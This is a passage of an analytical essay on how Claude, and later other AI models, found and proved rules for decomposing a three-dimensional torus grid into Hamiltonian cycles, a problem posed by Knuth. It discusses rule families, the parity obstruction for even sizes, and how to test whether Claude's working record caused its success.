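| 0 < *s* < *m* − 1 | *i* = *m* − 1 | *k* | *i* | *j* |
| 0 < *s* < *m* − 1 | Any other *i* | *j* | *i* | *k* |
| *s* = *m* − 1 | *i* = 0 | *k* | *j* | *i* |
| *s* = *m* − 1 | Any other *i* | *j* | *k* | *i* |

The first cycle shows why *m* has to be odd. It raises *i* only in layer 0 when *j* = *m* − 1, so it should visit all *m*² points with *i* = 0 before moving on to *i* = 1. While *i* is 0, *k* goes up by 2 (modulo *m*) between visits to layer 0. For *m* = 5, *k* takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, which are all the possible values. For *m* = 4, it takes only the values 3 and 1, and the cycle moves on after visiting half the points with *i* = 0.

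Claude found the construction but didn't prove it. It tested its program for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and Stappers tested it for every odd size up to 101. Knuth proved the construction for all odd *m*, and Kim Morrison soon checked his proof in the proof language Lean.

### One decomposition in six

Knuth then asked how special Claude's rule was. In the rules he called "Claude-like", the choice at a point depends only on whether each of *i*, *j* and *s* is 0, *m* − 1 or in between. That gives 27 combinations, one for each point of the smallest grid, where *m* = 3. Every decomposition of that grid therefore defines exactly one such rule, which treats every in-between value on a larger grid as if it were 1.

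Of the 11,502 cycles that visit every point of the smallest grid, 1,012 still do when extended in this way to *m* = 5. Of those, 996 also work for *m* = 7, and all 996 work for every odd *m*. Of the 4,554 decompositions, 760 (about one in six) consist entirely of these 996 cycles. If the three cycles in a decomposition generalized independently, the proportion would be about one in 1,500.

Anyone who knew this family could have solved the odd case by picking decompositions of the smallest grid at random and extending each one. This would take about six tries on average, and twenty tries would be enough 97% of the time. Claude's backtracking program found a decomposition in a tenth of a second. It would tend to find similar ones in succession, which could raise the number of tries, but hardly enough to matter. Checking would also be quick, because Knuth's counts imply that a Claude-like rule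 that works for 3, 5 and 7 works for every odd *m*, though nobody knew that when Claude ran its tests.

The observation at exploration 30 narrows the family much further. If the choice in layer 0 depends only on *j* and the choice in the other layers depends only on *i*, a rule consists of nine choices among six options. That gives 6⁹ rules, about ten million, compared with 10²¹ Claude-like rules in total. A laptop could test all ten million.

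Enumeration within the family can yield a simpler rule than Claude's. A correspondent known as Exocija found one that depends only on *s* and *j* by passing text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* gives the proof. The rule is number 369 on Knuth's list of 760, and Knuth remarks that reading the whole list would have revealed it.

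So the hard part was finding the family, which required describing the grid in layers and treating all the in-between values alike. The first idea appeared in exploration 15. Claude also found solutions for the smallest grid in explorations 15 and 18, and probably in 20. If these three were like randomly chosen solutions, there was a 42% chance that at least one would generalize. Claude may therefore have had a solution that generalizes in its files for ten explorations without trying to extend it.

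The same count makes the last step weaker evidence of reasoning. Knuth writes that Claude found its solution "by deducing where to look", which fits exploration 30 well. But if one decomposition in six generalizes, a model that just extended a stored solution and ran the test would also succeed fairly often, and its log might look similar. The excerpts don't show how many versions of the rule Claude considered between noticing the pattern and writing the program that worked.

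A small calculation would show how much the layers contributed. One could extend all 4,554 decompositions using *i*, *j* and *k* instead of *i*, *j* and *s*, and count how many still work for larger grids. If about one in six do, exploration 15 was dispensable, but if almost none do, it contributed most of the progress.

### The even grids

Claude made much less progress on even sizes. During exploration 24, it found solutions for *m* = 4, 6 and 8 but saw no way to generalize them. When Stappers asked it to continue after the odd case, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run programs correctly, so Stappers stopped the session. Long records of failure have harmed other models' performance and may have done so here. A few days later, Claude worked on the even case for another four hours and was running programs again, which suggests that the state of the session caused the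 breakdown, not the mathematics.

In those four hours, it built part of a rule in layers and used a search to repair the rest. Stappers reports that it spent the last part mostly speeding up the search instead of looking for a construction. It had already identified that approach as a dead end in the odd case, after exploration 25. Stappers then suggested a standard constraint solver, which found solutions within seconds, but again only for one grid at a time.

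Other people finished the problem with other models. On 4 March, Ho Boon Suan reported a rule for even *m* from 8 upwards, generated by OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex. Ho had tested it on every even size up to 200 and some up to 2,000. Two days later the newer GPT-5.4 Pro, given a prompt that contained the finished rule and a link to Knuth's note, proved that the rule always works, in a paper that Ho did not edit. According to *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), the rule is unusual only in the last two layers, where it splices many short cycles into three long ones. Since Claude and Stappers already had solutions for 4 and 6, the proof settled every size above 2.

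Keston Aquino-Michaels used two agents that shared data, one running GPT and the other Claude, to find a simpler rule for even *m* and another for odd *m*. Aquino-Michaels calls the method multi-agent structured exploration, and Knuth praises the accompanying analysis of how the agents worked together. The success is consistent with the idea that a second model can supply an approach the first one misses. But the pair also had more computation, a different procedure and Knuth's note to build on, so a comparison with Claude's solo attempt can't separate the second model's effect from the effects of these other differences.

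Sanghyun Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, found an independent proof for all sizes and an obstacle specific to even sizes. One natural approach starts with the first cycle always raising *i*, the second *j* and the third *k*. This produces many short loops, which one can try to join by swapping arrows between two of the three colours. Five such swaps are enough when the size *m* is odd, but no number of them works when *m* is even.

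A loop through *n* points amounts to *n* − 1 swaps of two points. For *m* = 4, each colour in the starting pattern has 16 loops of four points, which makes 48 swaps, or 144 for all three colours. The solution needs three loops of 64 points, which makes 189 swaps. Each trade changes the total by an even number, so no series of trades can turn 144 into 189. For *m* = 3 the totals are 54 and 78, which differ by an even number, so this obstacle does not arise.

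This is a powerful form of pruning, because a few lines of arithmetic rule out an approach that a search could pursue forever. It is unknown whether Claude lost time to this obstacle, but Knuth's account of the even case contains nothing like this argument, whereas exploration 29 had supplied one in the odd case. In September, *Hamilton Decompositions of Equal-Side Directed Tori* (Park, 2026) extended the theorem to grids with two or more dimensions.

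### Did the record cause the success?

The odd case shows a model using its own record, but it doesn't show that the model failed cold and then succeeded because of feedback. The session began with the bare problem and some instructions about record-keeping, and all the failures occurred within it. Knuth mentions no other sessions on the odd case. By itself, one success in one session is compatible with any success rate above about 5%, and people are more likely to write about a session that worked.

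Judging from the log, Claude probably didn't find the rule in this session purely by luck over 31 independent attempts. The final rule uses the layers from exploration 15 and a solution from exploration 20, and it drops the symmetry that exploration 29 had ruled out. An independent thirty-first attempt would have started without these results, though it might have recreated them. Describing the grid by *i* + *j* + *k* is a natural idea for a mathematician, and a solution for the smallest grid takes a tenth of a second to compute. The log shows how Claude reached the rule, but not how often it would have done so by another route.

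Stappers had to remind Claude to document its progress after every two or three programs. These reminders contained no mathematics, so they can't have given the solution away, but they kept Claude recording its work. Stappers also had to restart Claude when it stopped on random errors, and each restart risked losing results. Claude succeeded even though some search results were lost, so it evidently didn't need a complete record, though nobody knows what the missing part contained.

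The isolating design for short retry prompts can be adapted to a long session like this one. Each condition would give Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and the same total number of tokens:

- fresh sessions that clear the context and the files after every program
- sessions that continue from the full record as it stood after exploration 29
- the same record without any of the solutions to single grids
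- the solution from exploration 20 and the layer coordinates, without the failures
- the list of failures, without the solutions or the coordinates

If the first condition succeeds as often as the second, the record was unnecessary. If the fourth succeeds as often as the second, the useful part was an example and a good set of coordinates, and the failures helped only by leading Claude to them. The fifth condition would test whether knowing what doesn't work is enough to redirect the model. If the full record raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, about 23 sessions per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The original session took only an hour.

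The model would have to be Opus 4.6, or another that finished training before Knuth's note appeared, and it would have to run without web access. The answer may be in newer models' training data. In August, Google (2026) listed "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" among seven open problems that Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved with a team of agents. If this is the same problem, complete solutions had been online for five months, so the result is poor evidence of what the model can do cold.

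### Mathematics from a single prompt

Later in 2026, OpenAI's models solved many open problems without anything like Stappers's coaching. Earlier that year, in February, OpenAI had attempted the ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions whose answers mathematicians had kept unpublished. OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, and added an appendix of prompts showing how its staff had interacted with the models. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the move from that "chaotic sprint", in which people steered the model, to a simple prompting strategy that generates proofs automatically.

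In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten long-standing problems that an internal version of its Astra model had solved. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes to mean $2,000 per problem. Willison also points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

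The October release gives a better idea of how often attempts fail. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the unreleased model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

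Whether a problem is unsolvable cold depends on the model as well as the problem. Opus 4.6 needed 31 explorations to find one rule in February and never found the other. By October, a single prompt was often enough for a different model to make progress on problems that had been open for years. The two sets of problems differ, so this comparison doesn't measure improvement on Knuth's problem. Still, an experiment that finds a benefit from feedback with one model may find none with its successor, because the successor no longer fails.

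A reasoning model can try several approaches in response to a single prompt, however, and those it abandons remain in its context, just as Claude's failures remained in its file. The prompt can also contain more than the problem. OpenAI released the prompt behind its proof of a 50-year-old conjecture, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort. In Claude's case, some of the push to keep working came from a person.

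The roughly 3,600 problems on which the October model made no reported progress would be good for testing feedback if researchers first ran many more fresh attempts on them. By the 5% standard used earlier for runs of failures, one failed attempt rules out only a success rate above 95%.
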